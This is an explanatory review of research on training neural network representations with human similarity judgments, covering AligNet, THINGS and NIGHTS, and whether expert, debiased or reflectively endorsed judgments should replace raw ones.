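# Training AI Representations on Corrected, Expert or Idealized Human Judgments

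## Human similarity judgments as a training target, and reasons to correct them

A neural network that works with pictures or words turns each item into a long list of numbers, called a representation or an embedding. Researchers treat this list as the item's position in a space with one dimension per number. Items with similar lists lie close together, and the network responds to them in similar ways. Lampinen and Greff explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025) that a good representation places two photographs of sheep close together and a sheep far from a cake. Search engines and recommendation systems use these distances to find items that resemble a query, but the resulting scores often fail to match human intuition (*Aligned Machine*, 2026).

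Psychologists have long studied which things people find similar, mostly by asking them. Machine-learning researchers now use these similarity judgments to adjust networks so that things people find similar are close together in the representation. This often helps a network generalize to new categories and unfamiliar images. But people make mistakes, and a network that fits their judgments closely will reproduce those mistakes. Some researchers therefore propose fitting networks to better judgments, such as those of experts, or those that people would stand by after thinking it over. It is much less clear whether a network trained that way would still generalize better.

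### How researchers collect the judgments

Researchers usually collect similarity judgments with triplets. A person sees three items and picks the odd one out, which marks the other two as the most similar pair. In a common variant, one item is the reference, and the person picks whichever of the other two is more similar to it.

Some researchers ask people to rate the similarity of pairs of items on a scale. These ratings are comparable only if everyone reads the scale the same way, and the method assumes that people have conscious access to how similar two things seem to them. Triplet judgments require neither assumption, which is why *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) relies mainly on them.

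Much of the work on images draws on *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). Paid online workers saw photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, three at a time, and clicked on the odd one out. They earned 10 cents for 20 triplets and typically spent just under three seconds on each triplet. The team discarded about 15% of the answers, mainly from workers who clicked implausibly fast or in repetitive patterns, and kept 4.7 million from 12,340 people. The photographs form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the collection covers less than half a percent of them, although each pair of photographs appeared about eight times on average.

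Hebart and colleagues told workers to focus on the object, but deliberately did not tell them what should make an object the odd one out. One person may go by shape and the next by use, so the judgments mix different criteria, and the dataset records only which object each person chose. Researchers can instead specify the criterion. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, some participants judged triplets by appearance, others by what the items are for, and others by where one would expect to find them.

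Whether people judge two items to be similar also depends on the third item shown with them. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants treated chrome as similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but as dissimilar when it was tin. The study therefore defined the similarity of two materials as the probability that people pair them, averaged over all possible third materials.

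### From clicks to a training signal

To train on these answers, researchers first need a number for how similar two items are inside the network. A common choice is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Write $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of items $i$ and $j$. A triplet then has three similarities, one for each pair, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

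$$P(a,b) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij}) + \exp(S_{ik}) + \exp(S_{jk})}$$

Here $a,b$ stands for any of the three pairs. The most similar pair gets the highest probability, and the three probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the network in small steps to raise the probability of the pairs that people chose, by minimizing the average of $-\log P$ over those pairs.

Researchers differ in what they adjust to fit the judgments. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) starts with a linear transformation of a trained network's representation, plus a penalty that restrains the transformation. Hebart and colleagues used no image network. They gave each object 90 adjustable numbers, fitted them to people's choices with the same softmax rule, and ended up with 66 dimensions, most of which have a recognizable meaning, such as being related to plants.

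An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 100 people see a whale, a shark and a cow. Sixty pair the whale with the shark, 30 pair the whale with the cow, and 10 pair the shark with the cow. What similarities would reproduce these shares? Dividing one share by another cancels the bottom of the fraction:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.3} = \exp(S_{\text{whale,shark}} - S_{\text{whale,cow}}), \quad \text{so} \quad S_{\text{whale,shark}} - S_{\text{whale,cow}} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

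In the same way, whale–shark must exceed shark–cow by $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, and whale–cow must exceed shark–cow by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The answers determine only these differences, because adding the same amount to all three similarities leaves every probability unchanged.

A network that starts with three equal similarities gives each pair a probability of one third. Training pushes each pair's similarity up or down in proportion to the gap between the share of people who chose that pair and the network's current probability. Whale–shark is 27 percentage points too low, so its similarity rises. Shark–cow is 23 points too high, so its similarity falls. Whale–cow is only about 3 points too high, so it barely moves at first. The pushes vanish once the network's probabilities are 60 percent for whale–shark, 30 percent for whale–cow and 10 percent for shark–cow.

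This only works if the training data keep the minority answers. If a team records only the most common answer, the network is trained as though whale–shark were right 100% of the time. No finite difference in similarity can produce that probability, so training keeps pushing the whale towards the shark and away from the cow until something else stops it. A soft target avoids this by keeping the share of people who gave each answer. A typical triplet in THINGS has at most one answer, which is too few to calculate shares. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) estimated the missing shares with a statistical model of the whole dataset in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, the *Nature* paper that introduced the AligNet training method. They then trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities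 and is zero only when they are identical.

### Noise, bias and the noise ceiling

If a model has to name one pair in the whale triplet, it can agree with at most 60 people out of 100, by answering whale–shark. A whole dataset has the same kind of limit, which researchers call the noise ceiling. It is the highest agreement with human answers that a model can be expected to reach, given how much people agree with each other.

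Hebart and colleagues measured this ceiling by showing sets of 1,000 triplets to many different people and averaging the share who gave the most popular answer to each triplet. The result was about 68%, compared with 33% for blind guessing. Their fitted model came close to the ceiling, predicting 64% of the answers it had not seen. The method slightly overstates the limit, because luck helps decide which answer is most popular in a small sample. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a stricter procedure in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the preprint of the AligNet paper. They held out one person at a time and checked that person's answer against the majority of the rest.

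Hebart and colleagues also showed some triplets to the same worker twice, at least 16 trials apart, and the two answers agreed 86% of the time. Some workers may have remembered their first answer, so this is an upper bound on their consistency. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that a good part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. In the whale example, all 100 people might be wavering and would answer differently tomorrow, or 60 might firmly choose the shark and 30 the cow. The shares would be the same, but only the first case is noise in the sense of variation that averages out over many answers.

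Bias is a systematic departure from some stated standard, and averaging does not remove it. The 60% figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 people, and about half a point with 10,000. If the standard puts the whale with the cow, the larger survey only measures the wrong answer more precisely. The noise ceiling does not detect this bias because it measures agreement, not correctness, so it would be 100% if everyone shared the same misconception.

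Good experimental design can turn some biases into noise. For example, if people slightly prefer the picture on the left, showing the pictures in a fixed order distorts the same pairs every time, but if the order is random, as it was for THINGS, the preference should largely average out. The effect may be small anyway. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, swapping the two options changed the answer in only 5% of trials. Randomizing the order doesn't correct errors that come from false beliefs, such as the belief that whales are fish.

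### What goes wrong in ordinary judgments

That belief is an example of ignorance, the simplest reason to correct a judgment: the person lacks a fact that bears on the answer. A second flaw is reliance on surface resemblance, where someone knows perfectly well that a whale is a mammal but clicks on the basis of fins and a streamlined body. (Networks have this weakness too, often more severely. Lampinen and Greff describe a triplet of a fox, a starfish and a cat in which most people reject the starfish, while most vision models reject the cat because of its background and texture.)

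Order and context can change people's judgments of the same items. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer in view, people chose the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignored the deer grouped the two vehicles and chose the dog.

Finally, prejudice can make a judge group people by ethnicity or sex when the task calls for some other comparison. Face perception also varies with group membership. Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, asked participants which of two edited faces looked more like an original. White and Asian participants gave more weight to skin color and cheek shape when the face came from the other group, and to facial proportions and forehead height when it came from their own. This difference in perception does not by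 itself show prejudice, but it does show how a network trained on one group's answers would learn that group's way of seeing everyone else.

Neither of these last two teams tried to remove the effect it found. Born and colleagues built context into their model, and mention removing it from the human judgments only as an alternative. Huang and colleagues argue that a model should match particular groups of people, because their metric is meant for uses such as privacy protection, which require predicting whether a human viewer would still see two faces as similar. A corrected judgment would be worse than a raw one for that purpose. Correction makes sense when the network is meant to be accurate about the items themselves rather than to predict what people will say about them.

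### Four possible targets

The simplest choice is the raw target, which is ordinary people's uncorrected judgments. In the whale example, these are 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a network that fits those shares places the whale nearer to the shark.

An expert target comes from people with tested knowledge of the domain. Zoologists who judge by ancestry would almost always pair the whale with the cow rather than the shark, since whales and cows are both mammals. Their choice depends largely on the criterion, and the same zoologists might well pair the whale with the shark if asked how animals move through water.

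To build a debiased target, researchers keep people's ordinary answers and subtract the estimated effect of one named bias. Suppose the bias is attention to body outline, and it inflates only the whale–shark similarity. That similarity exceeds the whale–cow similarity by 0.69. Subtracting less than 0.69 leaves the whale closer to the shark, though by a smaller margin, while subtracting more makes it closer to the cow. The corrected answer can therefore depend on how accurately the researchers estimate the bias.

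A reflectively endorsed target consists of the judgments people keep or adopt after learning more, deliberating and examining their own inconsistencies. The 100 people might learn that whales breathe air and nurse their young, and then notice that they had paired a bat with a mouse rather than a bird. Many would probably switch to the cow. Others might say they had been thinking about where animals live and stay with the shark, so the final shares would have to be measured.

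Choosing a corrected target, whether expert, debiased or reflectively endorsed, assumes that the 60 people made an error, and whether they did depends on the standard they are held to. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case about training chatbots on human approval. They argue that raters without expertise reward fluency, confidence and length, and that developers should measure accuracy against external standards such as forecasting scores. Forecasts can be scored because they eventually come true or fail, but similarity judgments can't be scored until someone decides what kind of similarity is wanted.

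### The open question

In their *Nature* paper on AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues write that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable. They suggest that future work explore how to learn from human knowledge "without imitating human imperfections". *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, an earlier survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), warns that researchers might choose which humans a system should match without noticing, and that they must consider this choice and the biases that may follow from it.

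Correcting human judgments could also make a network worse. The survey cites an experiment in which networks moderately aligned with humans learned worse from a few examples than networks with either very high or very low alignment. If that pattern holds widely, a correction that moves a network partway from human judgments might lose the benefit that motivated the training. The supposed error may also be useful. Whales and sharks have similar shapes because both have to move through water, so a network that has learned to group them together has learned something true about animals, even if it is not their ancestry.

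## What models gain from matching raw human judgments

AligNet provides the best evidence that human similarity judgments help networks generalize. Correcting those judgments should not destroy that benefit. How easily it could do so depends on where the gains come from, and a large part of AligNet's improvement does not come from people.

### How AligNet works

Fine-tuning a network on THINGS, which means continuing a finished network's training on this new data, works badly. THINGS has millions of answers but only 1,854 photographs, and Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful networks quickly overfit such a small set of images and lose many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two networks with a range of training settings and tested the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Almost every version was worse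 than the original network at recognizing these categories from one example each.

The team therefore used the human answers to adjust only one network, the teacher, and let the teacher produce training data for the others. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large network that had learned from images paired with text. The team left the network itself unchanged and fitted an affine map on top of it, which turns each representation $x$ into a new one, $x' = Wx + b$. Here $W$ is a square grid of numbers and $b$ is a list of numbers. Training chose both to minimize

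$$\text{mismatch with human shares} + \lambda \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert^2$$

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the soft targets and the teacher's probabilities. The second term penalizes $W$ for differing from $\bar{w}I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. Multiplying by $\bar{w}I$ scales every entry of a representation by the same amount, so every item keeps its nearest neighbors. This even scaling incurs no penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how steeply the penalty rises for any other change $W$ makes to the space.

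The map raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS triplets from 44.2% to 61.7%. Muttenthaler and colleagues put the noise ceiling at 66.67%, so the map closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the teacher's original score and that ceiling.

Next, the team ran ImageNet through the adjusted teacher and sorted the images into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups items around shared centers. They built ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. They then recorded the probability that the teacher gave to each of the three possible pairs, without having people judge any of the triplets.

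Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a procedure called distillation. Suppose the teacher gives 80% to pairing a lizard with a frog, and 10% to pairing each of them with a fern. A student whose representation of the lizard was close to that of the fern will move it towards that of the frog. Another penalty limits how far the student's weights move from their original values, which helps preserve what it had already learned. The students included image classifiers, a network that writes captions, and self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels.

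### How much the students improved

The students matched human judgments much more closely than the original networks did on Levels, a new set of triplets collected from 473 people. On triplets of three broadly different things, the original networks agreed with the majority answer 35% to 57% of the time, and the students 66% to 69%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. A student can beat that figure because it approximates the average person, whose answers are less noisy than an individual's.

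The team tested whether this helped with other tasks by freezing each network and training a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled image per category. The AligNet version did better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. One network, DINOv2, became 2.7 times as accurate at recognizing pet breeds.

The students were also more robust. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and every student improved on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. In the four BREEDS datasets, the training and test images of each category show different subtypes, so a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles. Every student improved on all four.

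The detailed results of this work are mixed, although the Max Planck Society's press release, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), describes consistent improvements and no loss of performance. Eight of the 40 one-shot comparisons showed no improvement, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted images and artistic renderings. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained less than SigLIP, and on unusual versions of ImageNet the effect was negligible or harmful. The benefit may therefore shrink as networks get better. Size alone does not seem to be the reason, because the largest ordinary ImageNet classifier gained the most, 8.3 points with ten examples per category, compared with 2.4 for the smallest.

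### The missing hierarchy

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that people's odd-one-out choices can help a network recognize poodles because networks already make many fine distinctions well but represent the coarse ones poorly. Ordinary training does little to correct this. As *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* points out, a classifier has to separate tabby cats from raccoons and from other cats, but nothing in its training directly rewards placing tabbies nearer to the other cats than to the raccoons. Networks that learn to match pictures with captions have a similar gap, because once a group of images is far enough from everything unrelated, its exact position hardly affects the training loss.

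THINGS fills this gap because its triplets are random. Three random objects rarely include two breeds of dog, so the answers mostly record broad divisions, such as animals versus tools. In one of the original classifiers, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of their color, texture or background. After AligNet training, they were closer to other animals. A classifier whose only example of an animal is a lizard is then more likely to recognize a horse as an animal.

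The team also trained a network from random starting weights on AligNet data alone. On two of the BREEDS datasets, it did as well as the students that had ordinary training first. But with one example per ImageNet category, it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Those BREEDS datasets seem to require mostly coarse structure, whereas telling 1,000 categories apart also takes detail that the teacher's triplets do not supply.

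Adding coarse structure can destroy this detail. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* compares two linear maps that fit a network to THINGS. The naive map only keeps the numbers in $W$ small. It left just 12.2% of ImageNet images with the same nearest neighbor as before, and the network became worse at downstream tasks. The other map, gLocal (short for "global-local"), minimizes

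$$(1-\alpha)L_{\text{global}} + \alpha L_{\text{local}} + \lambda \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{global}}$ measures how poorly the model fits human choices, $L_{\text{local}}$ grows when images change neighbors, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbor. The network got better at learning from a few examples and at spotting images that don't belong in a collection (anomaly detection).

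The naive map matched human judgments slightly better than gLocal did, but it made the network worse. So closer agreement with people does not by itself improve a network. Even a target with accurate corrections could fail in the same way if fitting it disrupts the network's fine structure.

### How much of the gain comes from people

AligNet students learn from both human-like similarities and a strong teacher. To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues built UnaligNet, a training set made with the same triplet procedure but without the affine map, so it uses no human answers. Students trained on it kept most of the one-shot gain. The human-adjusted teacher added a small but statistically significant further gain, which appeared in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset.

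The choice of triplets mattered more. One-shot accuracy was consistently and substantially lower when the team drew ImageNet images at random instead of using clusters. Triplets based on ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those based on clusters.

The human answers had a larger effect on which images the students treat as similar. The team selected the 200 pairs of images on which the AligNet and UnaligNet versions of a classifier disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the content of the two images in each pair was. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.12 with the UnaligNet version's. The UnaligNet version appeared to rely more on superficial features such as color and style.

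For one-shot classification, then, correcting the human answers risks losing only the small difference between AligNet and UnaligNet. A team that compares its corrected network with an untouched one could credit the correction with gains that come from distillation.

On BREEDS, even the teacher improved after training on data it had generated itself, and some students outperformed it on one dataset. Muttenthaler and colleagues see this as a hint that the human contribution matters more on these tests, but the evidence is weak because sorting the images into clusters could also have supplied coarse structure.

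### Different judgments help with different tasks

In THINGS, people compare objects of different kinds. In NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures, they compare pictures with roughly the same content that differ in pose, layout, shape, color or the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more like a reference picture, and the collection includes only triplets on which they agreed. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on NIGHTS in 2024 beat the original networks at several tasks. The 2025 paper also found that networks matched to human perception are better for working out from brain signals what a person is looking at.

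The NIGHTS training loss for one triplet is

$$\max(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}}))$$

where $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance from the reference to the picture people chose, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the picture they rejected. The loss is zero once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05, and training then leaves that triplet alone.

In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuned networks did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth, and 16 of 20 on segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to an object or region. They also got better at instance retrieval, such as finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot. Retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, although it stayed above the starting level. The networks mostly got worse at classifying ordinary photographs.

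The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of triplets from other sources. BAPPS, which consists of small image patches with distortions such as blur, had little effect on counting and retrieval. Triplets built from ImageNet labels, with two images from one category and one from another, also had little effect. THINGS worsened performance on both tasks. The researchers suggest that NIGHTS helps because its images vary in the features these tasks require. For example, many of its triplets contain different numbers of objects, which could explain the better counting.

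THINGS can still be a useful source of judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues also failed when they fine-tuned directly on THINGS, but they got good results by passing the same answers through a teacher model. The comparison changes the pictures as well as the answers, so it can't show how much of the NIGHTS advantage comes from human judgment and how much from well-chosen pictures.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, moved the human judgments to the start of training. They took an untrained CLIP, a type of network that learns to match pictures with captions, and trained its image half on NIGHTS. They then trained the whole network on 15 million captioned pictures. For comparison, they trained a second network from random weights on the captioned pictures alone. The NIGHTS-trained network reached 18.9% accuracy on ImageNet without any training for that task, compared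 with 15.1% for the other. It scored higher on 23 of 29 classification benchmarks, lower on five and the same on one. The NIGHTS stage took about 3 GPU-hours, and the rest of the training about 3,800.

That is a large gain for so little effort, but it does not show that the human answers were responsible. The comparison did not include a network first trained on the same pictures with shuffled or computer-generated answers, so almost any sensible initial training might have helped. Hu and colleagues also note that an unusually lucky or unlucky random start can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, about the size of the difference they found. Both networks are also weak, so the advantage may not carry over to strong ones.

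Still, ordinary classification improved here, but it mostly got worse when researchers fine-tuned fully trained networks on NIGHTS. This may be because later training can overwrite whatever is unhelpful in the judgments, while fine-tuning at the end leaves it in place.

### High, low and middling agreement

If human judgments help, it seems natural to expect that the more a network agrees with people, the better it will learn. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relationship instead. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to $j$ than to $k$?" The student interprets the answers in its own representation. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's answers are false there. Each answer then carries only

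$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the student needs about $1/C$ times as many answers as a student who agrees perfectly. With 10% of answers false, it needs 1.9 times as many. With 30% false, it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 50% false the answers tell it nothing. But if 90% are false, the student can reverse every answer, and needs only 1.9 times as many again.

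The two researchers then compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The networks that agreed most or least with people learned better from few examples than those in between. Robustness showed a similar pattern. On ImageNet-A, the five networks that agreed most with people averaged 44.6% accuracy, five near the middle averaged 18.4%, and the five that agreed least averaged 30.0%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that matching people is often sufficient for good generalization, but not necessary.

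The data fit the theory less well than this suggests. In the theory, the worst student disagrees with the teacher exactly half the time, but the bottom of the U in the data is the average network, and image networks usually agree with people more often than chance. The networks that agree least with people are therefore probably not reversing human answers, and may be good for other reasons. Every network in the BEiT family agreed very little with people and learned well from few examples. Nobody trained these 491 networks to be more or less human-like, so the U does not show what would happen to a single network if a correction moved it away from human judgments.

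The formula does show that a network needs less information to learn something new when it agrees with whoever defines the task. If a correction changes 2% of the network's answers and the task still follows the raw judgments, the network needs about 16% more information. The correction reduces the information needed if the task follows the corrected standard instead. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give the example of a 16th-century alchemist who learns little from watching a modern chemist's experiments because he has the wrong idea of how materials behave. They also say that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, networks should match the underlying laws rather than people.

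Later work supports the idea that networks can do well without being human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared networks with human ratings of distorted images. Larger networks matched the ratings less closely, as did networks trained with stronger data augmentation and regularization, two standard ways to improve generalization. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that networks that match people's coarse judgments tend to be easier for people to interpret, and concluded that fidelity to fine visual detail matters less for interpretability. If so, a correction that disturbed the coarse groups could reduce interpretability as well as accuracy.

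### From similarity to values

Similarity also affects how a system generalizes from praise and blame. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied simple learners that receive a table of similarities between 50 actions and find out by trial and error how people score them. The learner predicts the score of an untried action from the scores of similar actions. With two tried actions and one new one, a simplified version of the prediction is

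$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1 + y_2)}{\sigma^2 + p}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the known scores, $c$ is the new action's similarity to each tried action, $p$ is the similarity between the two tried actions, and $\sigma^2$ is an action's similarity to itself. Suppose both tried actions were thefts with a score of −3, $\sigma^2$ is 1, and $p$ is 0.2. If the new action is another theft and the learner's table gives $c = 0.6$, the learner predicts a score of −3 and will avoid the action. If the table wrongly gives $c = 0.1$, the learner predicts −0.5 and may well try it.

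In simulations, the researchers started with similarities that matched the true scores exactly, replaced some of the scores with random ones, and recalculated the similarities. Over more than 2,300 runs, replacing more scores led to lower rewards and more immoral actions. Beyond a certain point, the learner did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity.

Wynn and colleagues then collected real people's scores for short descriptions of actions and used language models to get the similarities between descriptions. Learners practiced on 25 actions before facing 25 new ones. Those with more human-like similarities generally earned higher scores and took fewer immoral actions. Errors in the similarities between practiced and new actions hurt performance more than errors in the similarities among practiced actions. The pattern held for most of ten kinds of rating, including honesty and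 fairness, but not for predicting how difficult new actions would be. It was much weaker when large language models chose the actions directly, because most of these models rarely chose immoral actions.

These experiments show how a mistake about similarity can lead to a mistake about values. If people treat two medicines as alike because the boxes match, a learner that copies them will transfer a bad score from one medicine to the other. But the experiments used human similarity judgments as the standard, so they do not test whether people's own errors do harm. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a bias pushes many judgments in the same direction. Raw judgments may even be the better target for predicting what people will approve of, since people's approval of new actions could depend on the same mistaken similarities.

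### Where the gain might come from

Extra supervision of any kind is the best-supported explanation for most of AligNet's one-shot gain, since UnaligNet achieved most of it without human answers. But the kind of supervision probably matters too. The human-adjusted teacher did add to the gain, and in the NIGHTS experiments extra triplets from ImageNet labels barely helped with counting or retrieval. If the kind of supervision didn't matter, corrected judgments would work about as well as raw ones, as would a good teacher with no human input, and teams could correct judgments without making the model worse.

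The gains could also come from the coarse hierarchy. If so, corrections within a broad category should do little harm. Moving the whale away from the shark and toward the cow keeps it among the animals, so a classifier that separates animals from vehicles should work as well as before, and one that separates mammals from fish should improve. Harm would come from corrections that break up the broad groups, as might happen if experts judged organisms by the chemicals they contain and put some animals with plants. The NIGHTS results suggest a broader prediction, that a correction should matter most for tasks that rely on the feature it changes.

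The gain could also come from graded uncertainty, the information in soft targets about how close each judgment was. AligNet students did learn some of this: on coarse triplets, their uncertainty correlated at about 0.5 with the time people took to answer, compared with less than 0.2 for the original networks. There is less evidence that graded uncertainty helps with downstream tasks. The NIGHTS gains came from triplets on which people agreed, so there was little uncertainty to learn. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that their affine map, which uses soft targets, did no better on downstream tasks than gLocal, which uses single answers.

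If graded uncertainty does matter, an overly certain correction could do harm. In the whale example, the shares are 60% for whale–shark, 30% for whale–cow and 10% for shark–cow. If zoologists all chose whale–cow, the corrected shares would be 0%, 100% and 0%, and the network would no longer learn that a shark is more like a whale than like a cow. A correction to 30%, 60% and 10% would also put the whale closer to the cow than to the shark, but would keep that information.

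## Deciding what counts as an error in a similarity judgment

Before correcting similarity judgments, a team has to choose a standard of correctness. Every correction of the whale triplet so far has moved the whale toward the cow, which treats the 60 people who paired it with the shark as mistaken. They were mistaken if the question was which two animals are most closely related, but right if it was which two a swimmer is most likely to confuse. The team could check judgments against a fact outside the judge, such as ancestry or a medical diagnosis. It could also ask whether the judgments help with a stated purpose, or whether the judges would stand by them after thinking it over.

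### Similar in what respect?

The best-known argument that similarity depends on people's purposes comes from Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Suppose that two things are more alike the more properties they share, and that every possible grouping of things counts as a property. In a world that contains only a whale, a shark and a cow, the whale and the shark share two properties: belonging to the group "whale and shark", and belonging to the group of all three. Each of the other pairs also shares two. With $n$ things in the world, any two of them share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because a group that contains both can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$ things. Counting shared properties therefore never makes one pair more similar than another.

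Most of these properties are trivial, but Goodman argues that counting only the important ones would not give a fixed standard of similarity, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and color, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Another of his examples works as a triplet of glasses, containing water, hydrochloric acid, and water with a drop of red dye. The red liquid is the odd one out by appearance, but the acid is the odd one out for someone who wants a drink.

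Goodman concludes that "similar" is incomplete until someone says how two things are alike, just as "to the left of" is incomplete until someone says what the thing is to the left of. He also thinks the word becomes redundant once they do, because "whales and cows are similar in being mammals" means only that both are mammals. If he is right, a team with a clear standard hardly needs similarity judgments and could train its network on the facts directly.

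Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, agree that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, but object that this account ignores how people combine many properties into a single judgment. When two things are alike in many ways, what is true of one is often true of the other, whereas a single shared property is little evidence of others. Human judgments may help networks generalize partly because they combine many properties. If so, a narrow standard could make the judgments more accurate but less useful.

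People also choose a respect in which to compare things when a researcher doesn't name one. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, so the first set drew attention to political systems, while the second drew attention to geography. The two groups were in effect answering different questions, so neither was wrong about Austria.

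The usual training formula cannot represent this. If each pair of countries has one fixed similarity, the softmax makes the ratio of Sweden's share to Hungary's depend only on how similar each is to Austria:

$$\ln\frac{0.49}{0.36} \approx 0.31 \qquad \ln\frac{0.14}{0.60} \approx -1.46$$

Fitting the first set of answers requires Sweden to be 0.31 more similar to Austria than Hungary is, while fitting the second requires it to be 1.46 less similar. A network with one fixed similarity per pair can only compromise between them, and the difference then looks like noise or error. So a team that uses the standard formula has already assumed that a pair's similarity does not depend on which other items are shown.

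THINGS gave people no criterion for similarity, so the respects in which they compared objects depended on the objects themselves. The question of whether their answers are correct resembles one Goodman discusses about laboratory measurements of sensory qualities such as pitch. He argues that the laboratory results create a measure of similarity rather than reflect one, because nobody can hold everyday conditions steady enough to check the results against ordinary judgments. The same seems true of THINGS. Its answers define how often people pair two objects under the experiment's conditions, so apart from noise they can be wrong only by some further standard.

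### What science adds

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people acquire better standards of similarity over time. In a passage from "Natural Kinds" (1970), reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a sense of similarity that humans have as animals. Natural selection presumably shaped this sense to the extent that it helps people predict what will happen. It changes as a person grows up, and eventually scientific theories provide their own standards, which depend less on how things immediately look.

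Young children are at an early stage of this development. Medin and colleagues report that when researchers ask how a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically answer that both are round and fluffy, while adults typically answer that both hold water and give it back later. The adults' answer is more useful for predicting what a cloud will do next.

A good argument for correcting similarity judgments is that corrected judgments can support better predictions. People who know that whales are mammals, for example, can predict that whales have lungs and produce milk. But if natural selection favored our untrained sense of similarity because it supports good predictions, then raw judgments also contain information about the world that a correction could remove.

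A team that relies on scientific standards also has to choose among them. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, asks whether biological classifications are natural because they represent form and function or because they capture evolutionary history. Whales belong with sharks by form and function and with cows by evolutionary history, and both groupings support true predictions. Quine gives a reason to prefer standards that predict well, but the team still has to decide what to predict.

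### Three standards of correctness

Outside facts are useful for identifying errors because someone can check them without asking anyone what seems similar. Two moles may look identical to a patient, but a biopsy can show that one is a melanoma and the other is harmless. A patient who pairs them has made an error by the standard of diagnosis, no matter how many people would do the same.

But a diagnosis only establishes whether two moles belong to the same category, and training a network also requires deciding how close to place them. Doctors could judge whether a melanoma is closer to a harmless mole or to another kind of skin cancer by cause, by appearance under a microscope or by treatment, and the biopsy doesn't determine which of these to use. An accurate diagnosis can also be irrelevant to the task. For example, a surgeon deciding how to close a wound may care more about where the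 mole is than what it is.

Judging by success at a purpose avoids this problem, because the purpose determines which differences matter. Kazeev and Phan want developers to choose results in advance, such as whether a business plan leads to a viable business, and score an AI system's advice by those results. They concede that someone has to choose the result. An educational recommendation, for example, could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They answer that the choice depends on the user's goal.

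That is harder to apply to a representation, which may serve many users whose goals the developers don't know. One person might use the same list of numbers to sort holiday photographs and another to identify fish. The developers could choose a mixture of tasks, but they would have to decide how much each one counts.

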